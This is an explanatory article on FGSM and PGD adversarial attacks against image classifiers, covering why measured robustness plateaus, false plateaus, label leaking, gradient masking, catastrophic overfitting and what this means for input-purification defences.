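# Why FGSM and PGD attacks stop improving on standard image datasets, and what that does to the measured gains of input purification

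## Adversarial attacks, perturbation budgets and input purification

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier return the wrong label. Researchers most often compute these changes with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), and use both to measure how well a classifier, or a defence built around it, holds up. One such defence is input purification, which cleans each image before the classifier processes it. In these measurements, the attack typically gets stronger for a number of steps and then plateaus. What the plateau means depends on the quantity the attacker maximises and on how large a change the test allows.

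### The classifier and its loss

A classifier takes an image, which is a list of pixel values, and outputs one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of a K-class network into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. For an image whose correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is L = −ln p_y, which increases as the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

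Suppose a three-class network gives a picture of a cat the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, with "cat" first. Softmax yields 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the loss is −ln 0.66, about 0.42. If changing the picture swaps the first two logits, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.24, the loss rises to 1.42 and the label is wrong. An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss, which training lowers by adjusting the weights.

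An attack can raise the cross-entropy loss on many images without causing any new errors. In a ten-class problem, a loss below ln 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct prediction, because the right class then has more than half the probability. A loss above ln 10 (2.30) guarantees an error, and between those values the prediction can be right or wrong.

### The datasets

Most experiments on these attacks use a few public collections of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side, and is easy enough that classifiers passed 99.7% accuracy years ago. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) is a harder replacement in the same format, with ten classes of clothing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is far larger, with hundreds of object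 categories and millions of images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Attack papers generally use its 1,000-class version.

A greyscale image has one value per pixel and a colour image has three. An MNIST digit therefore has 784 values, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and an ImageNet image at the common size of 224×224 has 150,528. The number of values matters a good deal to the attacker.

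### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could simply replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, so every test fixes a perturbation budget, written ε. Let x be the original image and δ the change. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ of size at most ε

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the attacker's maximization the inner part of a larger problem, in which the defender chooses the network's weights so that the highest loss the attacker can cause stays small. Adversarial training solves this larger problem approximately by training the network on attacked images.

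A norm measures the size of the perturbation δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, max |δ_i|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of all δ_i².

Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which research code divides by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attack change each value by up to eight levels, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change that much at once. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes this as the most common budget for CIFAR-10. Papers do not always say which scale they use. Mądry and colleagues write ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, on the 0 to 255 scale, and ε = 0.3 for MNIST, on the 0 to 1 scale, so the MNIST budget is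 much larger, at 76.5 levels.

An ℓ2 budget lets an attacker choose between changing a few values a lot and changing many values slightly. With ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker may shift a single value of a CIFAR-10 image by 127.5 levels, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human eyesight exactly. A budget can also be too large to test anything. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the scale can turn any picture uniformly grey, which no classifier can label.

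### FGSM: one step

To raise the loss, the attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel value. The gradient ∇L supplies this: it has one entry per value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The same backward pass through the network that training relies on computes it cheaply. FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses the gradient once:

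x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget towards higher loss. If the loss is linear in the image, this raises the loss as much as possible under an ℓ∞ budget, because the total change in loss is a sum with one term per value, and each term is largest when its value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

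The same reasoning explains why such small changes work. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, FGSM shifts the output by ε·m·n, so with a fixed budget per pixel, the shift grows with the size of the image. At ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times m for a CIFAR-10 image and about 4,700 times m for an ImageNet image. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 to drive a simple softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network to 89.4%. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3.

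Real networks are only roughly linear, and only close to a given image, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss after pixels change by eight intensity levels.

### PGD: many steps

PGD deals with this by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. It starts from a random point within the budget, and then repeats:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

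Here α is the step size, and Π projects any value outside the budget region to the nearest allowed one. The attack also clips values to the valid pixel range.

With a budget of 8, PGD can move a value of 120 on the 0-to-255 scale anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start adds 7, the value begins at 127. If the gradient entry there is +0.004 and the step size is 2, the value goes up to 129, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Projection then brings it back to 128. PGD next computes a new gradient for the whole changed image. If this entry has turned negative because the other values have changed, the next step lowers the value to 126. FGSM takes only one step, so it would have moved the value from 120 straight to 128 or 112 and left it there. A value that starts at 252 could reach 260 under the budget alone, but clipping stops it at 255.

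For an ℓ2 budget, PGD usually takes steps of length α along the gradient rather than its sign, and the projection scales the total perturbation down to length ε if it is longer.

The random start lets the attacker run PGD several times on one image and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), for example, used 20 steps of size 0.25ε and three restarts on Fashion-MNIST. AutoAttack, the standard bundle introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), counts an image as broken if any of four different attacks succeeds. Two are PGD variants with automatic step sizes. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

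### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The two can differ widely. Salvatore and colleagues study a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Durgule's normally trained Fashion-MNIST network had 91.61% clean accuracy and classified none of the 10,000 images correctly under PGD.

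A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its perturbation budget. Durgule also trained a network on images attacked with ε = 0.1. The network kept 72.98% robust accuracy at that budget but only 8.35% at ε = 0.2.

Measured robustness depends just as much on the attack. A successful attack produces a misclassified image that anyone can check, but a failed attack does not prove that no such image exists. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, giving up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed images, and a 20-step attack evaluates about 20 of them. A better search may find misclassified versions of some images that survived the attack. Robust accuracy under any finite attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack within the budget.

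Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, with the same perturbation budget for all three attacks. These results establish only that the network's robust accuracy at that budget is at most 45.8%.

An upper bound on robustness from a particular attack can be nearly useless. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image. The adversarial examples still existed, and the earlier attacks had failed to find them. A mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the label would give a lower bound on robustness, but Carlini and Wagner note that such proofs are much harder in practice.

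### Input purification

Adversarial training changes the network's weights. Input purification leaves the classifier as it is and places another function in front of it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, write the whole system as f(g(x)), with g for the purifier and f for the classifier. The appeal is practical. Developers train the purifier without reference to the classifier or to any particular attack, so one purifier can protect an existing network against attacks its makers never considered. The main kinds are:

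- Filtering, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and so blurs out fine patterns.
- JPEG compression, which throws away detail that people barely notice, and with luck the perturbation too.
- Generative models, which have learned what natural images look like and rebuild the input as a similar, natural-looking picture.

Wang and colleagues list twenty purifiers, eleven of which rely on diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators. They mark all except the mean filter and JPEG as random, meaning the same input can come out differently each time, so the classifier may get it right on one run and wrong on the next.

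A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it can generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses only the last part of that process. It adds a moderate amount of random noise to the incoming image and then has the diffusion model remove it. *NADD* (2026) describes the added noise as diluting the attacker's carefully arranged pattern. The denoising then pulls the image back towards the kind the model learned from. If too little noise is added, the perturbation survives, but too much also hides the object, and the model may then produce a sharp, plausible picture of the wrong class.

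Purifiers alter clean images too, so they usually lower clean accuracy, by an amount that depends on easily overlooked details such as image resizing. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied diffusion purifiers to the inputs of an AI agent that reads photographs and web pages. On questions about text in photographs, one purifier lowered the agent's clean accuracy by 4.0 percentage points at the photographs' original resolution, and by 35.7 points when it first shrank them to 256×256 pixels, as its official version does.

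A grey-box attack on a purified classifier computes its perturbation on the classifier f alone and ignores the purifier g. An adaptive attack targets the whole system, f(g(x)). For PGD, this requires a gradient through g, which takes a lot of computation and is easy to get wrong when g is a diffusion model with many denoising steps. High accuracy under a grey-box attack shows that the purifier disrupts perturbations made for the classifier alone, which is useful to know if real attackers will be unaware of the purifier. It gives only a loose upper bound on accuracy against attackers who know about it. Lin and colleagues describe even the accuracy under their adaptive attack as an upper bound.

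Evaluators tend to run PGD until its result stops changing. On Durgule's networks, the average loss flattened before the twentieth step, and Mądry and colleagues saw the same rapid levelling-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This plateau could mean that the attack has already succeeded on every image, that the remaining images have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or that such examples exist but the attack cannot find them.

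## What it means for an attack to stop improving

An attack saturates when more steps or a larger budget no longer lower robust accuracy. If robust accuracy is zero at that point, the saturation is a floor. If it is above zero, the saturation is a true plateau when the images still classified correctly have no adversarial example within the budget, and a false plateau when such examples exist but the attack cannot find them.

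When robust accuracy reaches zero, the attack has no room left to improve, and no further proof is needed. When accuracy levels off above zero, the images still classified correctly may have no adversarial example within the perturbation limit, or the attack may have failed to find one. These two cases look identical on a graph of robust accuracy against PGD steps. A single result can also mix them, with most of the remaining images safe and the rest missed by the attack.

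A plateau across budgets is easier to judge than one across steps. With ε at half the pixel scale, an attacker can turn every image the same grey. The classifier then gives them all the same label, which is right for at most a tenth of the images in a balanced ten-class test. If measured accuracy levels off well above a tenth as ε approaches half the scale, the plateau is false. There is no similar check for a plateau across steps at a small budget.

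### The linear case

The effect of an attack on a linear classifier can be calculated exactly. The classifier's score is s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value, b is a constant, and a positive score means the correct class. The score of an unmodified image is its margin, the amount by which the attacker has to lower the score.

A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, the sum of the terms w_i δ_i. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each term is lowest, at −ε|w_i|, when δ_i = −ε·sign(w_i), so the worst drop in score is:

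ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. An allowed change can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the image is safe exactly when its margin is larger than that. Clipping to the valid pixel range tightens the limits on some pixel values, but each one still has its own best setting for the attacker.

FGSM finds this worst case in one step. The cross-entropy loss for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−s)), and its gradient with respect to the image is −w/(1 + e^s). The denominator is always positive, so the gradient's sign is −sign(w) everywhere, and a full-budget step lands on the worst corner of the budget region. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This is a true plateau because no other attack within that budget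 could break the remaining 1% of images.

PGD reaches the same corner more slowly. Because the sign of the gradient never changes, every step moves each value by α in the same direction. Starting from the original image, PGD takes about ε/α steps. From a random start it can need up to 2ε/α, because some values may begin at the opposite edge of their range. After that, the projection undoes each step.

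Take w = (2, −1, 0.5) and a margin of 0.3. The weights have an ℓ1 norm of 3.5, so each PGD step with α = 0.02 lowers the score by 0.07 until the budget runs out:

| PGD steps | Score at ε = 0.08 | Score at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| 6 or more | 0.02 | −0.05 |

At ε = 0.08 the worst drop in the score is 0.28, and the label stays correct however many steps the attack takes. At ε = 0.10 the worst drop is 0.35, and the label is wrong from the fifth step on. The image becomes vulnerable at ε = 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086. An evaluator who stopped both attacks after four steps would record a score of 0.02 each time, even though the image is safe at ε = 0.08 and one step from failing at ε = 0.10.

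### How one bend produces a false plateau

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Such networks are linear in patches: the gradient stays constant within a patch and jumps at its edge. A single bend is enough to hide an adversarial example. Suppose the attacker may change one pixel value by δ, with ε = 0.1, and the score is:

s(δ) = 0.30 − δ − 7.5·max(0, −0.04 − δ)

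The score peaks at δ = −0.04 and falls on both sides, much faster on the left. PGD starting from the original image (δ = 0) with a step size of 0.02 therefore moves right, reaches δ = 0.1 after five steps, and stays there with a score of 0.20. The evaluation counts the image as robust, even though at δ = −0.1 the score is −0.05 and the label is wrong. As in the linear case at ε = 0.08, the attack has fully converged, and more steps would not help.

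A random start can help here. If PGD starts anywhere between −0.1 and −0.04, which is 30% of the range, it moves left and finds the error. One start therefore succeeds 30% of the time, three starts 66% and ten starts 97%. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call this part of the region the basin of attraction of the adversarial example. With one random start, PGD's chance of success is the fraction of the budget region that lies in the basin of some adversarial example.

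In a real image the basin may be far smaller. If reaching an error required each of 20 pixel values to start in a particular 30% of its allowed range, a random start would succeed about once in 29 billion tries, so no practical number of restarts would expose the error.

### Evidence from many random starts

Mądry and colleagues were early to study closely whether real networks have many such hidden errors. They restarted PGD from random points around images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The loss rose in much the same way on each run. For five images from each dataset, they used 100,000 starts per image, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers.

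The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the budget region. On the straight line between two of these end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Mądry and colleagues concluded that the loss has many separate maxima of nearly equal height. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss would find much better ones, and took this as a reason to treat PGD as close to the worst case. They acknowledged that their search could not exclude isolated maxima with much higher loss.

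If 100,000 starts all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that any undiscovered basin fills less than about 3 parts in 100,000 of the budget region. The 20-pixel basin above is nearly a million times smaller than that limit.

Nearly equal losses can also correspond to different predicted labels. In the linear example, the scores of 0.02 and −0.05 give losses of 0.68 and 0.72 but fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Something similar happened with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD, 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Their interpretation of the losses may well be right for most images, but the reported robustness still fell by almost four points when the same attack used more steps and restarts.

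An attack can also stop improving as random restarts are added, and this plateau is just as hard to interpret. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. It reports that the network's accuracy levelled off at nine random restarts, and treats this as evidence of robustness. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that in other networks, logit squeezing made adversarial examples harder to find without making the networks robust. Many restarts, combined with a search over PGD's settings, did find them. Because the networks differ, the earlier result does not refute the later one, but it shows that logit squeezing can produce false plateaus.

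### Comparing PGD with exact answers

For small networks, software can determine whether any allowed change to a given image alters its label. Tjeng and colleagues rewrote each ReLU as a yes-or-no variable plus a few linear constraints, which turns the question into a mixed-integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Given enough time, a solver either finds such a change or proves that none exists.

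They applied this to four MNIST networks with the same small architecture, each trained for a different budget, and settled every test image. Expressed as robust accuracy, their results were:

| Budget ε | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Share of PGD's survivors that had an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 4.0% |
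| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 16.1% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD missed almost no images that had adversarial examples. At ε = 0.4, about one in six of the images that survived PGD had an adversarial example it had missed. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD misses images most often when their nearest adversarial example is close to the edge of the budget. They explain that when the nearest error is far from the original image, errors probably fill less of the allowed region, so PGD is less likely to reach them. They also note that a developer could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial examples sit just inside ε, which would make it look robust to PGD. In the one-pixel example, the errors begin at a distance of 0.092, just inside the budget of 0.1.

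Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, ran a related test on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For ten MNIST digits and each of the nine wrong labels, they compared the change found by a strong gradient attack with the exact smallest change that works. For ℓ∞ changes, the two differed by under 12% on average in the cases the solver completed. The researchers took this as support for Mądry and colleagues' view. In many cases, though, the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found.

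As in the one-pixel example, gradient descent had settled in a local optimum. Random steps before the descent did not help much, while a small step towards the known best answer made the descent converge to it. Restarts are therefore a weak test for this kind of miss, and an attacker who does not already know the answer cannot take the helpful step. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) reports a strong linear correlation, again on small networks, between the distances found by a pool of attacks and the exact ones. These results suggest that gradient attacks estimate the exact distances well on average but miss on particular images, which matters for robust accuracy because it is counted image by image.

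Exact solvers take too long on larger networks. A faster way to confirm a true plateau is to prove as many images safe as possible and see how few remain undecided. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained networks that verification software could handle. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, their network had 98.55% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the software proved 98.53% of images safe. The gap is about two images in 10,000, so this is effectively a true plateau. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69% and proven accuracy was 35.84%. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports gaps of 1.00 to 2.67 points between PGD accuracy and proven accuracy for four MNIST networks at ε = 0.2, measured on 300 images.

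Networks that allow such proofs can be less accurate. Melis and colleagues also adversarially trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for the same budget, and it reached 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, against 53.69% and 36.69% for the provable one. Within its limit of 1,000 seconds, the software could not prove any of the first ten images safe on the ordinary network. The 41.99% could still be accurate, but it is an upper bound with no proven lower bound.

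### Flat loss at three levels of robustness

Average loss is no better a guide than accuracy. Durgule trained the same two-layer convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST in three ways: on clean images only, on a mix of clean images and images attacked at ε = 0.1, and on the same mix at ε = 0.2. He recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack with one random start on 3,000 images that each network classified correctly.

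The loss flattened early on all three networks and at both budgets he tested, 0.1 and 0.2. Yet the networks' robust accuracies at ε = 0.2, which he measured separately with three restarts, were 0%, 8.35% and 68.24%, in the same order. The loss therefore flattened early whether robust accuracy was zero, close to zero, or far above it.

Durgule goes further and argues that loss curves hardly distinguish robust networks from weak ones. The average final losses of the two adversarially trained networks differ by only 0.052, while their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by almost 60 points. But the loss curves come from attacks at a smaller budget, ε = 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies are also close (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar losses are roughly what one would expect. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a loss can stop rising at any level of robustness.

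He found that the networks differed more clearly in the step at which each image first failed. Most images on the clean-trained network failed at the first update. On the ε = 0.1 network, failures were spread over many steps, and on the ε = 0.2 network, many images survived the whole attack. But this measure contains the same information as the accuracy curve, since the images that have not failed by a given step are the ones still counted as correct. It shows how quickly the attack breaks the images it can break and gives no information about the rest. Durgule used one small network and one dataset, and did not run AutoAttack, so some of the 68.24% may be images that PGD failed to break but another attack could.

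### An ensemble defence that fell from 48.4% to 0%

If nobody can prove that the images an attack failed to fool are safe, an evaluator can try a different attack. For example, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for the same training method.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines one such case in detail. The defence was an ensemble, which adds together the predictions of several networks. Its developers had trained the networks to give different probabilities to the wrong classes, hoping that a change that fooled one network would not fool the others. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.5 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

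Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious before running any experiments. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble had beaten a leading adversarially trained network, 30.4% to 27.8%, which they thought unlikely. The basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, had also tended to do better than PGD. The original evaluation had used ten steps of size ε/10 for both attacks.

The linear case suggests why that setting was poor. Ten steps of ε/10 add up to ε, just enough for BIM, which starts from the original image, to reach the worst corner. PGD starts from a random point, where on average half of the pixel values are more than ε from the edge they need to reach. On a linear classifier, PGD would therefore achieve only about three quarters of the worst drop, while BIM would achieve all of it. The ensemble is not linear, so this may explain only part of BIM's advantage.

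Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack in stages, using the developers' own code and trained networks:

| Attack | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| PGD, step size three times larger | 26% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 20% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 10% |
| PGD, more than 250 steps | 10% |
| PGD, 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack, 20 steps | 5% |
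| Brendel & Bethge attack, repeated on the survivors | 0% |

The 48.4% came from attacks that had not finished. For the 10%, PGD had converged. More steps changed nothing, and from 250 steps on the curve looked exactly like a true plateau. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, treats these as separate faults. In the first, the attack stops too early, and in the second, it gets stuck where no adversarial example is in reach. More steps or a larger step size can fix only the first.

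Running the attack three times per image brought the accuracy down to 7%, which shows that a few random starts were enough to find adversarial examples for some of the images that had survived. For the rest, Tramèr and colleagues switched to the Brendel & Bethge attack. It starts from a misclassified image well outside the budget and moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original, looking for a point within the budget. PGD instead starts near the original and moves outwards.

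They used adversarial examples that PGD had made at ε = 0.15, fifteen times the budget under test, as starting points. PGD could therefore fool the ensemble with a large enough budget, so a complete loss of usable gradients is an unlikely explanation for the plateau at 10%. A common sanity check, running the attack with a very large budget to see whether it succeeds, would probably have found nothing wrong, even though every image that had survived 250 steps of PGD had an adversarial example within 0.01.

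## Why the one-step attack FGSM stalls, and can weaken as the budget grows

FGSM can reach a false plateau for a simpler reason than PGD. Its single step finds the worst case on a linear classifier. But if a network's loss is curved within the budget region, the gradient at the original image may give a good direction for a short step and a bad one for the full step.

### Overshooting

Suppose an attacker may change one pixel value by δ, anywhere between −1 and 1, and the margin of the correct class is:

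g(δ) = 0.5 − 4δ + 4δ²

The label stays correct while the margin g is positive. At δ = 0 the slope is −4, so moving right lowers the margin. FGSM moves right by the full budget to δ = 1, where the margin is 0.5 − 4 + 4 = 0.5, the same as at the start, so the label is still correct. PGD with a step size of 0.25, starting from the original image, reaches a margin of −0.25 after one step and −0.5 after two. At δ = 0.5 the slope is zero, so PGD stops there, with the label wrong.

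The straight line that FGSM follows predicts a margin of −3.5 at δ = 1. The linear term lowers the margin by 4ε, while the curvature adds back 4ε², which grows faster and cancels the whole gain at ε = 1:

| Budget ε | Margin after FGSM | Lowest margin within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 | −0.50 |
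| 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

FGSM fools the classifier on this image at budgets between about 0.15 and 0.85 and fails at larger ones. The image is still vulnerable at larger budgets, because they also allow every smaller change. Across a test set, FGSM starts to overshoot at different budgets for different images, so accuracy under FGSM tends to flatten out or rise slowly as the budget grows.

In this example, a second gradient is enough to correct the step. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) derives the best step size for a quadratic loss from two gradients, one at the start and one after a trial step along the sign of the first. For a single pixel value, the formula is α₀ / (1 − s₁/s₀), where α₀ is the length of the trial step and s₀ and s₁ are the slopes of the loss before and after it. With the negative margin as the loss, a trial step of 0.25 gives slopes of 4 and 2, and the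 formula returns 0.5, where the margin is lowest. Real losses are only roughly quadratic, so one correction may not be enough.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested FGSM on ImageNet, with ε on the 0 to 255 scale. It lowered an undefended network's accuracy from 76.8% to 40.7% at ε = 2, but increasing the budget eightfold to ε = 16 lowered accuracy only four more points, to 36.7%. They also tried a one-step variant that moves towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Accuracy under that attack was 30.8% at ε = 2, 27.2% at ε = 4 and ε = 8, and 29.5% at ε = 16, so the attack became weaker at the largest budget. When they repeated the same kind of step 20 times in small increments at ε = 16, accuracy fell to 0.7%, so nearly all the images the network still classified correctly after the single step had adversarial examples within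 that budget.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on FGSM images. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8. A correct attack cannot produce this result, because leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Kurakin and colleagues call the effect label leaking. FGSM computes the loss from the true label, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. If images of one class tend to receive similar patterns, a network trained on them can learn to recognise the class from the pattern. The effect disappeared when Kurakin's team trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack, which does not need the true label. That network's accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on images attacked at ε = 8. The effect also disappeared under iterative attacks,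 presumably because their patterns are harder to predict.

Label leaking can go unnoticed. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that the adversarially trained MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM paper leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. The attack caused many more errors than that, so the accuracy figure looked normal. For one-step tests, the paper recommends computing the attack with the network's own prediction instead of the true label.

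Removing the leak did not make the networks robust, however. A network trained with the least-likely-class attack kept 73.9% accuracy at ε = 16 against that same one-step attack, but only 1.5% against the iterative version, barely more than the undefended network.

### How one-step training bends the loss

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why the one-step score can be misleading. One-step training lowers the loss on images that the one-step attack produces from the current network. It can do this by removing the adversarial examples, or by curving the loss near each training image so that the gradient there leads to harmless changes. Both give a low training loss, so the objective does not favour real robustness.

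To test this, they compared Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network with an ordinary one of the same architecture. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average, with a norm of 0.17 against 0.10, so the attack had a gradient to follow, but it pointed the wrong way. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations was 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the ordinary network. The one-step perturbations were also weaker against a third network, which had an error rate of 31.1% on those computed on the adversarially trained network and 39.2% on those computed on the ordinary one.

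This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues got around it by using half the budget for a random step before computing the gradient, which raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An iterative attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random step was a better start than a gradient step around these images.

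### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training does not always fail in this way. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with several versions of the attack and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
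| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The early-stopping row shows that the first network was fairly robust for part of its training and then lost all of that robustness. Wong and colleagues named this sudden loss catastrophic overfitting. To check that the successes were real, they also used an exact solver, which proved 96.8% of MNIST test images safe at ε = 0.1 for a network trained with random-start FGSM and 96.7% for one trained with PGD.

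Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured only FGSM accuracy would have wrongly concluded that robustness had doubled. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and at a random point within the budget. It is 1 when the loss is linear within that budget, which is when FGSM is exact. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in one epoch.

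Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps by shortening the average perturbation, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it helps by exposing the network to more varied changes. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced every PGD training perturbation to a corner of the budget region, where each value moves by exactly +ε or −ε. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255, which matches the average length of a random-start perturbation, gave 45.35% with early stopping, and the random-start version gave 45.60%. Random-start training worked only up to ε = 9/255, and at 10/255 the network had 0% robust accuracy.

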